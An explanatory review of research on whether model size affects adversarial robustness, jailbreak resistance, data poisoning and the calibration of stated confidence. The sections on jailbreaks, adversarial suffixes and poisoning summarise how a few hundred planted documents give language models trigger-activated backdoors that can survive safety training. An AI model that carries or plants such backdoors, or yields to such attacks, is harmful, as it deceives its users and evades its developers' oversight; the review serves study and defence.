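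In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found that minor changes to a network's architecture, especially to its first layers, also made it considerably more robust on larger photographs.

The highest robust accuracy currently on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is 73.71%, from a WideResNet-94-16 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Judging from the sizes the paper gives for similar networks, it has about 366 million parameters. That is large for this task but only about a tenth of the size of a chatbot that runs on a laptop. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories instead of ten, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is 42.66%, from a network with about 267 million parameters.

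The leaderboard may lag behind current research. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models in the main CIFAR-10 test and found none published after 2024. The scores are also upper limits, because a better attack can lower them. A modified version of the record network scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10%.

### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. In 238 training runs, they trained networks of up to 316 million parameters, mostly on computer-generated images of varying quality. They found that the error under attack roughly follows the formula

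error = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and E is the error that remains however large both become. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs.

In this formula, extra parameters shrink only the first term, so they add little robustness to a network trained on too few images. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters but too few training images. Using the same computing power, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a 79-million-parameter network on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%. They also estimate that a developer could halve the ideal network size without losing robustness by training on more data, which would take about 10% more computing power.

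The last term in the formula leads Bartoldson and colleagues to predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. They estimate that human performance is also near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as their record network needed. On 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, this would take 3,000 years.

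Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) had already reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*. They trained 320 networks with 36 to 266 million parameters, varying the training method as well as the size. The best robust accuracy grew in proportion to computing power raised to the power 0.01, so ten times as much computing power would raise accuracy from 60% to about 61.4%. If this relationship held, going from 70% to 90% would require about 80 billion times as much. The exponent is rounded, but even if it were 0.015, the increase would be about 20 million times.

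Computing power in that study includes longer training and more thorough attacks during training, so the exponent doesn't measure the effect of parameters alone. Debenedetti and colleagues also built a program to predict a network's robustness from its settings. The most useful settings for prediction were the number of parameters, the training objective and whether the training data included generated images. With generated images, the number of parameters mattered more and most other settings mattered less.

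Part of the remaining gap comes from invalid test images. AutoAttack made Bartoldson and colleagues' best network mislabel 2,629 of 10,000 images, and three members of the team then labeled those attacked images themselves. Many no longer showed what the official label said. In one, a horse was so distorted that people disagreed with the label "horse". The researchers classed 727 of the images as invalid. If people labeled all the other attacked images correctly, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

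Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.49% and people an estimated 96.46%, so a gap of 17 points remains. This comparison probably favors people, because the attacks were aimed at the network. Three researchers are also too few to measure human performance precisely.

### Disturbances that are not aimed at a particular model

Most of the attacks in AutoAttack use a network's own parameters to find a damaging change. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, studied changes that don't depend on the model. They tested 36 image classifiers, with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on six groups of altered images. These included random color changes, geometric patterns laid over the picture, corruptions such as blur, and artistic renderings of familiar objects. Averaged over the six groups, the results followed the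 trend

attack success rate = 141.2 − 13.4 × log₁₀(number of parameters).

This gives about 42% for a model with 26 million parameters and about 20% for one with 1.1 billion. Larger models had usually trained on more images too. With the two effects separated, ten times as many parameters still lowered the rate by 12.5 points, while ten times as many images lowered it by only 0.5. The models also differed in design and training method, so the trend does not isolate the effect of size. But larger models also did better within the DINOv2 family, whose four models range from 23 million to 1.1 billion parameters and share a training collection.

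The results concern average performance under disturbance, not the worst case. A model that correctly classifies 90% of blurred or recolored photographs may still misclassify nearly all photographs that an attacker alters specifically to fool it. Zimmerli and colleagues leave such attacks to future work.

Their study also shows that a small network can catch up when its developer knows which disturbance to expect. Even faint geometric patterns laid over photographs had greatly reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, which has 26 million parameters. After they fine-tuned it on photographs partly covered by such patterns, it came close to human accuracy on the pattern used for comparison with people. The improvement extended to patterns with new shapes, sizes and rotations, but not to those with new colors.

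## Adversarial robustness of language models across sizes

An attacker can mislead a language model by altering text, just as they can mislead an image classifier by altering pixels. For example, adding a few words to a junk message may get it past a spam filter. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, tested whether small models resist such attacks better than large ones. They fine-tuned models of very different sizes for the same narrow tasks, which separates the effect of having few parameters from that of doing only one job.

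### Small and large models trained for the same tasks

Howe and colleagues tested Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same text, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models are more modern, but their developer hasn't released the training data, so Pythia gives the cleaner comparison of sizes.

The researchers fine-tuned each model as a two-label classifier on 20,000 examples of one task. The table shows the worst-case accuracy of the smallest and largest Pythia models on unaltered text.

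| Task | 7.6 million parameters | 11.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Is this email spam? | 98.0% | 99.0% |
| Is this film review positive? | 86.1% | 95.5% |
| Do these two passwords match? | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Which of these two words is longer? | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Which chatbot reply is more helpful? | 60.9% | 60.9% |
| Which chatbot reply is more harmless? | 59.4% | 68.8% |

On the spam and password tasks, the smallest model was nearly as accurate without an attack as one with 1,500 times as many parameters, so a difference under attack can't come from one model being better at the task. The last two tasks are less informative because even the largest model's accuracy was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

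Three automated attacks of different strengths then added a short string of meaningless text to each input. Each model's attack success rate covers only inputs that the model got right before the attack. The largest model's film-review figure therefore includes some reviews that the smallest model got wrong. These reviews are probably harder, so the comparison may slightly understate the largest model's robustness.

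### Attack success without adversarial training

On film reviews, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest, contrary to the popular belief that smaller models are more robust. But on spam, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On the word-length task, size made no apparent difference.

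The Qwen2.5 results were also mixed. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam, and not clearly on judging helpfulness. Size mattered less than it did for Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. Howe and colleagues also suspect that Qwen2.5's very large training dataset, much of it written by larger models, reduced the differences between sizes.

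Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to the robustness of a classifier that hasn't had adversarial training. This is compatible with the law of robustness, which concerns only what extra parameters make possible. The results also can't show which tasks are easiest to attack, because the strongest attack ran for longer on some tasks than others.

Larger models take more computing power to attack, because the attacker has to run the model many times. A model with ten times as many parameters needs roughly ten times as much computing power to run, even if it is just as easy to fool. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured how much two attacks achieved per unit of computing power against Qwen2.5 chatbots with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One attack achieved 19.7 times less against the largest model than against the smallest, and the other 2.6 times less. The largest model has 14 times as many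 parameters as the smallest, so the extra computing power needed to run it could explain much of the first figure. This may deter attackers with small budgets, but it doesn't make the model's answers under attack more reliable.

### The cost of adversarial training

Howe and colleagues next trained the classifiers adversarially. In each round, they added 200 newly attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from that pool and from unaltered text. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%.

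Larger models needed fewer training rounds, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took more computing power, and they needed more in total. Large models that started with an advantage kept it but didn't increase it. So small models can become robust to a known attack with less computing power than large models need.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the published data to estimate how quickly the cost grows. The analysis covers eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. On the spam task, the computing power needed to bring the strongest attack's success rate down to 10% grew roughly as

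N^0.60,

where N is the number of parameters. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computing power, but only about 40% as many training examples.

Pretraining compute grows faster with model size than the compute needed for the defense. Because all the Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, a model ten times as large takes ten times as much compute to pretrain. The defense used about 0.3% as much compute as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. Either amount is negligible for a company that pretrains its own models. For a hospital that downloads a finished model and fine-tunes it, the total compute matters more, which favors the small model.

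The exponent is uncertain because the training procedure changed with size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest in Canale's analysis for five, and the attacks used in training strengthened more slowly for the small models. Canale notes that this probably inflated the small models' costs, which would make the true exponent higher than 0.60. The four smallest models were trained the same way, but their results are consistent with anything from a cost that falls slightly with size to an exponent of 0.87. The estimates for the other three tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49, though the one for word length was too uncertain to classify.

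### Attacks that the training did not include

A developer rarely knows in advance which attack a model will face. Howe and colleagues therefore tested whether robustness to one attack carries over to others, and the effect of size depended on what changed:

- After training against the strongest attack, models of all sizes also resisted a weaker one. Size gave no advantage beyond the robustness the models already had.
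- After training against the weakest attack, small models gained more than large ones. The strongest attack's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models improved less.
- When the added text moved from the end of the input to a point nine-tenths of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness. Smaller ones improved more slowly with further training or stopped improving.
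- When the added text moved to the beginning, no model reliably resisted it. The researchers ran this expensive test only once for each model.

The third result is the study's best evidence that size helps against unfamiliar attacks, because all the models had trained against the same attack and only its position changed. But larger models lost this advantage when the position changed more. A small classifier may be adequate where its developer controls the format of the input, such as a form with fixed fields, and riskier where an attacker can put any text anywhere in the input.

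### The balance between attack and defense

Attackers and developers can both spend more computing power. To compare the effects, Howe and colleagues fixed the attack success rate on the spam task at 2% and asked how much an attacker must spend to reach it as the developer spends more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the results for each model lie roughly on a straight line, which corresponds to

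attack cost = c × (defense cost)^s,

where s is the slope of the line and c differs between models. If s were 1, doubling the defense would force the attacker to spend twice as much. For every model in the study, s was below 1. If it were 0.5, for example, a developer who spent four times as much would only force the attacker to spend twice as much. If both spent four times as much, attacks would succeed more often.

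A slope below 1 describes how attack compute grows relative to defense compute, not which is larger at any particular point. Larger models had higher lines, so attackers needed more compute to match the same amount of defense compute. Howe and colleagues argue that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large, adversarially trained model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

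That prediction extrapolates a trend beyond the models in which it was measured. The slope was also worse for the developer when the attack differed from the one used in training. Research on image classifiers is another reason for caution, since scaling improved their robustness but reaching human performance would have taken far too much compute. Still, if the prediction is right, developers of large models will have the advantage in the long run, while attacking a small model will continue to take less compute than defending it.

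### Chatbots and agents

Classifiers are easy to study because they have clear right answers. Attacks on chatbots, often called jailbreaks, usually try to get a model to answer a request it should refuse. Howe and colleagues ran one such test on Qwen2.5 chatbots with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and larger models were consistently more robust. Before any attack, the smallest model refused 56% of the harmful requests, and the largest refused 98%. Post-training had already taught these models to refuse, and the researchers think the larger ones learned more from it, as they did from adversarial training.

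Other studies disagree about the effect of size. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) found that jailbreaks succeeded much less often against larger models within the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, although the smallest models ran in compressed form and the largest through commercial services. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports only a limited correlation between agents' robustness and model size in a public competition involving 22 leading models.

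The earlier studies that Canale reviews also have mixed results. One found no link between size and robustness within families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In another, models trained on human feedback became harder to attack as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, while models without that training showed no trend. A third found a type of attack that took less effort against larger models. The second study supports Howe and colleagues' explanation that larger chatbots are safer mainly when post-training has taught them what to refuse.

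Reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, don't reliably become more robust with size either. A chatbot can learn bad behavior from a reward model that is easy to fool. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared three reward models from one family, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one attack succeeded more often as size increased. As far as the researchers knew, none of the three had been through adversarial training, so the result fits the mixed findings for classifiers without such training.

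### Why attack success rates may not be comparable

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows why plotting success rates from different studies against model size can be a misleading way to settle the disagreement. Studies use the same term for different measurements, and some of these differences can create or hide an effect of size.

One difference is the number of tries. Some studies give the attacker a single try at each request, while others count a success if any of several hundred tries works. If a try succeeds with probability p, and tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

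1 − (1 − p)^K.

One study that Chouldechova and colleagues examine reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two methods of attack, but it allowed the first method 392 responses per request and the second only one. The number of tries also affects comparisons between model sizes. Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of tries against a small model and 0.5% against a large one. With one try per request, the small model would look four times as vulnerable, but with 392 tries, the success rates would be nearly 100% and 86%.

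The requests also vary. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a collection in which chatbots answered between 31% and 52% of supposedly harmful requests without any attack. Some of the requests were innocent, such as a question about how adult websites charge for subscriptions. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests about political activity. On a collection like this, a model that answers harmless questions gets a worse score than one that refuses everything.

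Finally, most studies use another language model to judge whether an attack worked, and the judge may make different mistakes on different chatbots. The rate that a study should expect to measure is

(share of real successes detected × true rate) + (share of failures wrongly counted × (1 − true rate)).

Suppose two chatbots each give in to half of the attacks against them. For the first, the judge detects 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. For the second, it detects 90% and wrongly counts 30%, so the measured rate is 60%. The first chatbot appears safer, even though the judge is right 80% of the time for both. This matters when comparing sizes because small and large models write differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that measured success rates fall as chatbots give longer answers, which could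 reflect the judge's errors.

Howe and colleagues' classification tests avoid most of these problems because every model in a task faced the same kind of attack and each input had a known right answer. Their chatbot result is less reliable because it depends on a language model as judge. For the same reason, the disagreement among chatbot studies is weaker evidence that size has no effect than it seems.

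### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also plant documents in a model's training data, which is called data poisoning. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Researchers had often assumed that attackers would need to plant more documents to affect larger models, because larger models usually train on more text.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model they tested. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionally more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack did not succeed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035%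 of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

The researchers also trained the 600-million and 2-billion-parameter models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the number of poisoned documents still mattered more than their share of the training data. They found the same pattern when they poisoned the fine-tuning data of two finished chatbots. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect.

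A large model therefore gets little protection from its larger training set. It may be more exposed, because gathering more text from the web gives an attacker more places to plant a few hundred documents. A small model trained only on a company's own records would avoid that risk because of its data rather than its size. A small model distilled or fine-tuned from a general one may still be affected by documents planted in the original model's pretraining data.

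Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, and later studies disagree about whether the effects of poisoning persist more in smaller or larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted text that favored one company over a competitor in the training data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. For a given share of poisoned text, the bias was about equally strong at every size after pretraining. After the models learned to follow instructions, the smallest kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million parameters kept less than 15%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a hidden behavior survived clean post-training more often as models grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

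Both results may be right, because the studies planted different behaviors. Graf and colleagues tested a general preference, which ordinary instruction training might dilute, while Hu and colleagues tested a response to a specific trigger, which clean examples would rarely contain. Hu and colleagues also used the same amount of text, and therefore the same number of poisoned documents, for every model size. Graf and colleagues gave larger models more text and therefore more poison, which makes the weaker effect in those models more striking.

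Poisoning can also make a model worse at predicting clean text. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) found that performance on clean text worsened more steeply in larger models as the share of corrupted training data rose.

Removing a backdoor may depend more on whether the developer knows the trigger than on the model's size. Canale planted a backdoor in each of five Qwen2.5 chatbots, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and then gave them further safety training. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them were enough to remove the backdoor at every size. When they did not, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, including the smallest and the largest. The setup made removal harder than usual, because the safety training could counteract but not change the part of the model that held the backdoor.

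## Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model that makes mistakes can still be useful if its users know which answers to check. For example, a hospital could act on a model's answers when the model's confidence is above 95% and send the rest to a doctor. This works only if the confidence is reliable. Larger language models often do better on the most common test of reliability, but mainly because they get more answers right. Their confidence is not consistently better than that of smaller models at separating right answers from wrong ones.

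### Calibration error, discrimination and the Brier score

A model is well calibrated if nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other level of confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 80% to 90%, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin:

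ECE = sum over all bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

Suppose a small model and a large one both state 90% confidence in every answer. The small model is right half the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.40. The large one is right 85% of the time, so its ECE is 0.05. The large model is much better calibrated, but its confidence is no more useful for deciding which answers to check, because each model states 90% whether its answer is right or wrong.

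Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with a score called AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect discrimination scores 100%, and both models in the example score 50%, the same as chance. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a method that gave every answer 50% confidence when half the answers were right. Its ECE was zero and its AUROC was 50%.

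The Brier score takes account of both properties. It is the average of

(confidence − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and a model can expect its best score by reporting its true belief. In the example, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong one 0.81, so the small model scores 0.41 and the large one 0.13.

The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so a better score does not always mean more informative confidence. If both models stated their true accuracy every time, they would still score 0.25 and about 0.13. A model that guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875, which is better than the 0.25 of a model that is right half the time and always states 50%.

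Researchers can measure a language model's confidence by asking it to give a number for how sure it is, or by reading the probability that the network internally assigns to its answer. The two measures can differ a good deal, which explains some of the disagreement between studies.

### Larger image classifiers and overconfidence

The best-known evidence that smaller models are better calibrated comes from image classifiers. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a five-layer network with a 110-layer one on the CIFAR-100 photographs. The expected calibration error was 4.85% for the small network and 16.53% for the large one. Because the two networks had different designs, the researchers also took a single design and increased only its depth or only its width. Calibration error grew substantially in both cases.

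Guo and colleagues' explanation starts with the training penalty, which is −log(p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right label. The penalty for a correctly labeled image is 0.105 at 90% confidence and 0.010 at 99%. Once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the penalty further only by becoming more confident. A larger network can do this more thoroughly, and its extra confidence carries over to new images, where it makes more mistakes than on the training images. Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved that size was the cause, and they found that other changes in training practice also made calibration worse.

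They also found a remedy that takes little compute, called temperature scaling. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. With two labels and a temperature of 2, for example, a confidence of 90% becomes 75%. The most likely label stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The developer chooses the temperature using labeled examples kept out of training. After this correction, the ECE was 2.02% for the small network and 1.26% for the large one, so the large network was no longer at a disadvantage.

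In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that the most recent ones, such as vision transformers, did not follow the earlier pattern and were both accurate and well calibrated. Within most families, larger models still had slightly higher calibration error on ordinary images. In one family, the ECE after temperature scaling was about 0.018 for a smaller model and 0.024 to 0.031 for a larger one, depending on the pretraining data. On altered images, however, the larger models in most families were better calibrated. Size alone could not explain the differences between designs.

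Effects this small can depend on how researchers calculate ECE. With more bins, each bin holds fewer answers, so accuracy in a bin can differ from confidence by chance even if the model is perfectly calibrated. This inflates ECE more for less accurate models. Minderer and colleagues showed that in one model family, more accurate models looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

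They also asked which model someone should choose if one is more accurate and the other better calibrated. In one pair, the larger model's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, while the smaller model's ECE was 0.009 lower. They assumed that users could reject low-confidence predictions for a fixed penalty. The larger model had the lower overall penalty even when users rejected up to 70% of predictions.

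### Language models before and after post-training

Early work on language models tended to find that calibration improved with size. Xia and colleagues cite six studies for this, but one of them, by Minderer and colleagues, tested image classifiers and found that calibration tended to get slightly worse with size on ordinary images.

Another of the six, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), also tested models post-trained on human feedback, which looked very miscalibrated. Such training pushes a model to give too much probability to the responses that earn the most reward. Dividing the raw scores by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tests. The post-training had therefore made the models overconfident, but their confidence was still informative. The researchers warned that more intensive training might do damage that this correction can't repair.

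*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) argues that we should expect some conflict between calibration and truthfulness. A pretrained model that predicts text well will produce some false statements even under ideal conditions, and developers reduce these through post-training, which makes the model somewhat less calibrated. Comparing finished chatbots can therefore confuse the effect of size with that of post-training.

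### Small models that always sound confident

Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, tested 11 chatbots with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. Each model answered multiple-choice questions and stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from a school science set and from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite answers based on common misconceptions.

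The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% for every model on both sets. Larger models were better calibrated because accuracy rose with model size while stated confidence hardly changed, which narrowed the gap between them. The table shows the Qwen2.5 models' results on the science questions.

| Parameters | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after correction | Discrimination (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
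| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.022 | 52.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.091 | 49.2% |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.015 | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.026 | 57.9% |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 65.5% |

The correction in the fourth column is Platt scaling, which resembles temperature scaling but can also shift every confidence up or down. The shift matters for the weakest models, which were right less than half the time, because temperature scaling cannot lower a stated confidence of 90% below 50%.

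After the correction, the smallest model was about as well calibrated as the largest. But because its discrimination was close to chance, the correction did little more than give every answer a confidence of about 34%. Shen proved that no correction of this kind can improve discrimination, because the answers stay in the same order when ranked by confidence. Discrimination was a little better in the largest Qwen2.5 models, but high accuracy didn't guarantee good discrimination. Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters got 89.2% of the science questions right but had an AUROC of 50.9%.

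Shen then tested whether a developer could safely let these models answer some questions alone and pass the rest to a person. For each model and question set, Shen used 200 labeled questions to look for a confidence threshold above which the model was guaranteed, with 95% certainty, to be wrong at most 20% of the time. Only three of the 22 combinations had such a threshold, all involving the 7- or 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. None did when the limit was 10%, partly because 200 questions are too few to guarantee an error rate that low. The 14-billion-parameter model was in fact wrong on only 8.1% of the science questions it answered alone.

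Thresholds chosen on the science questions failed on TruthfulQA, where all five models that Shen tested this way exceeded the 20% limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. This is a good argument for using a model for one task, whatever its size. A developer who knows the task can collect 200 examples of it and use them to set the threshold, which is much harder when users may ask about anything.

Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, found a similar pattern in models' internal probabilities. They tested models with 109 million to 12 billion parameters on picking the true version of a factual statement from several alternatives. In most model families, calibration error fell as size increased. In the OPT family, it fell from 0.299 at 125 million parameters to 0.154 at 6.7 billion, while accuracy rose from 15.6% to 42.8%. Kissling and colleagues conclude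 that calibration improved mainly because accuracy rose, and they find this concerning.

How confidence was measured affected calibration as much as model size did. Averaging each model's confidence over five wordings of the same statement reduced the calibration error to 0.116 for the smallest OPT model and 0.024 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. With averaging, the smallest model was better calibrated than a model over 50 times its size without averaging, though it needed five times as many runs.

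Two models can match in size and accuracy and still differ in how far their confidence can be trusted. In the same study, the smallest OPT model and RoBERTa-base, each with 125 million parameters, both got about 16% of the facts right. But when confidence was measured as the gap between the two most likely answers, OPT's Brier score was 0.186 and RoBERTa's was 0.291 (lower is better). This is probably because RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next one, so it doesn't directly compute the probability of a sentence.

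### Discrimination in small and large models

Shen's small models rarely separated right answers from wrong ones, but they were asked only to write their confidence as a number. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) reports better results from internal probabilities. In the simplest method, the researchers showed a model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability the model gave to "yes". Other methods had the model compare several of its own answers or offered it the option "none of the above".

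The study tested nine methods on five models. The table shows each model's AUROC with whichever method worked best on each set of questions. The accuracy column covers only the medical questions.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, medical | AUROC, misconceptions | AUROC, academic | AUROC, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Unpublished | 45.1% | 70.8% | 62.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 41.0% | 69.2% | 64.9% | 74.3% |
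| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 30.4% | 73.1% | 68.9% | 69.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | About 4 billion | 20.5% | 73.4% | 69.7% | 69.6% |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3 billion | 18.9% | 61.8% | 71.9% | 73.6% |

GPT-4.1 was more than twice as accurate as the smallest model on the medical questions, but its stated confidence was no better at distinguishing its correct answers from its mistakes. A small model might therefore be a reasonable choice for a system that refers doubtful cases to a person, although it would have to refer many more.

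The comparison probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Picking the best of nine methods after seeing the results raises every score, and a developer would have to choose a method in advance. With the simplest method alone, scores on the misconception questions varied much more, from 50.9% for GPT-OSS-120B to 73.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, but still didn't favor the larger models. The five models also come from different families, and GPT-OSS-120B judged which answers were right, including its own.

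A weak model's mistakes may also be easier to spot. It fails on many questions it knows almost nothing about, while a strong model's mistakes are more often on questions where the wrong answer looks plausible. So two models with equal AUROC scores may not be equally good at judging the same set of answers.

### When the smaller model is better calibrated

Rai, Kothari and colleagues (2025), in *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent*, fine-tuned three models from one family, Llama 2, on the same two tasks. In the first task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the second, it decides whether two questions mean the same thing. ECE and the Brier score in the table use internal confidence. This Brier score adds up the errors on all possible labels, so it isn't comparable with the Brier scores above.

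| Task and parameters | Accuracy | Average internal confidence | ECE | Brier score | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, 7 billion | 85.5% | 84.9% | 0.013 | 0.22 | 99.0% |
| Inference, 13 billion | 88.3% | 83.2% | 0.055 | 0.19 | 98.7% |
| Inference, 70 billion | 91.1% | 80.2% | 0.110 | 0.17 | 89.8% |
| Same meaning, 7 billion | 89.0% | 90.4% | 0.014 | 0.16 | 99.0% |
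| Same meaning, 13 billion | 89.1% | 90.7% | 0.017 | 0.16 | 98.8% |
| Same meaning, 70 billion | 92.3% | 92.1% | 0.005 | 0.11 | 93.8% |

On the inference task, the smallest model had the lowest ECE and the largest had the best Brier score. On the other task, the largest model was best on both measures. The order also changed for stated confidence. On the inference task, the smallest model's average stated confidence was 13.5 points above its accuracy, while the largest model's was 1.3 points below.

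These results are compatible with Shen's. If confidence changes little with size while accuracy rises, the larger model will be better calibrated when both models are overconfident, as Shen's mostly were. When both are underconfident, as the Llama 2 models' internal probabilities were on the inference task, higher accuracy widens the gap between confidence and accuracy, so the smaller model is better calibrated. Neither case implies anything about discrimination, so Kapikiran and colleagues' finding can hold as well. The larger model tends to get a better Brier score because the score improves with accuracy. But stated confidence may not stay constant at much larger sizes, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model stated lower confidence than the two smaller ones.

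Confidence also changes too little when questions get harder. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), 11 models had an average stated confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. To vary difficulty within one task, the researchers gave the models a person's sex and current age and had them predict the age at which the person would die. The models then estimated the probability that this prediction was within a certain number of years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the true probability from official life tables. The average stated probability was 34.2% for a margin of one year, when the true probability was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, when the true probability was 92.0%.

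Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, and people show it too. It may help explain why small models tend to be overconfident, since the same question is harder for them. But the test also included an exception, in which the larger of two Llama 3.1 models was less well calibrated. The 8-billion-parameter version had an ECE of 0.142, and the 70-billion-parameter version had an ECE of 0.185. The larger model's predictions were about 5 points more accurate, but its average confidence was 12 points higher.

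Reasoning training seemed to matter more than size on this test. Overconfidence rose by about 9 points for every 10 points of added difficulty in both Llama models, but by half a point in DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering. The five reasoning models averaged an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished questions. Some needed careful calculation, and others were impossible to know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Within each generation, the model sold as the larger one had the better Brier score. The widest gap was between Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, at 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the 0.1875 of a model that guesses at random and says so.

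The companies don't publish these models' sizes, and part of the larger models' advantage comes from accuracy. The amount of reasoning also affected the score when size stayed the same. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning, 0.117 with the standard amount and 0.121 with the most. The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. However, its score matched that of the best-calibrated model, Claude Opus 4.6, to three decimal places.

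### Guessing and admitting ignorance

A model can also decline to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that language models make up facts partly because most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. They want test makers to change how existing tests are scored rather than add new tests for made-up facts.

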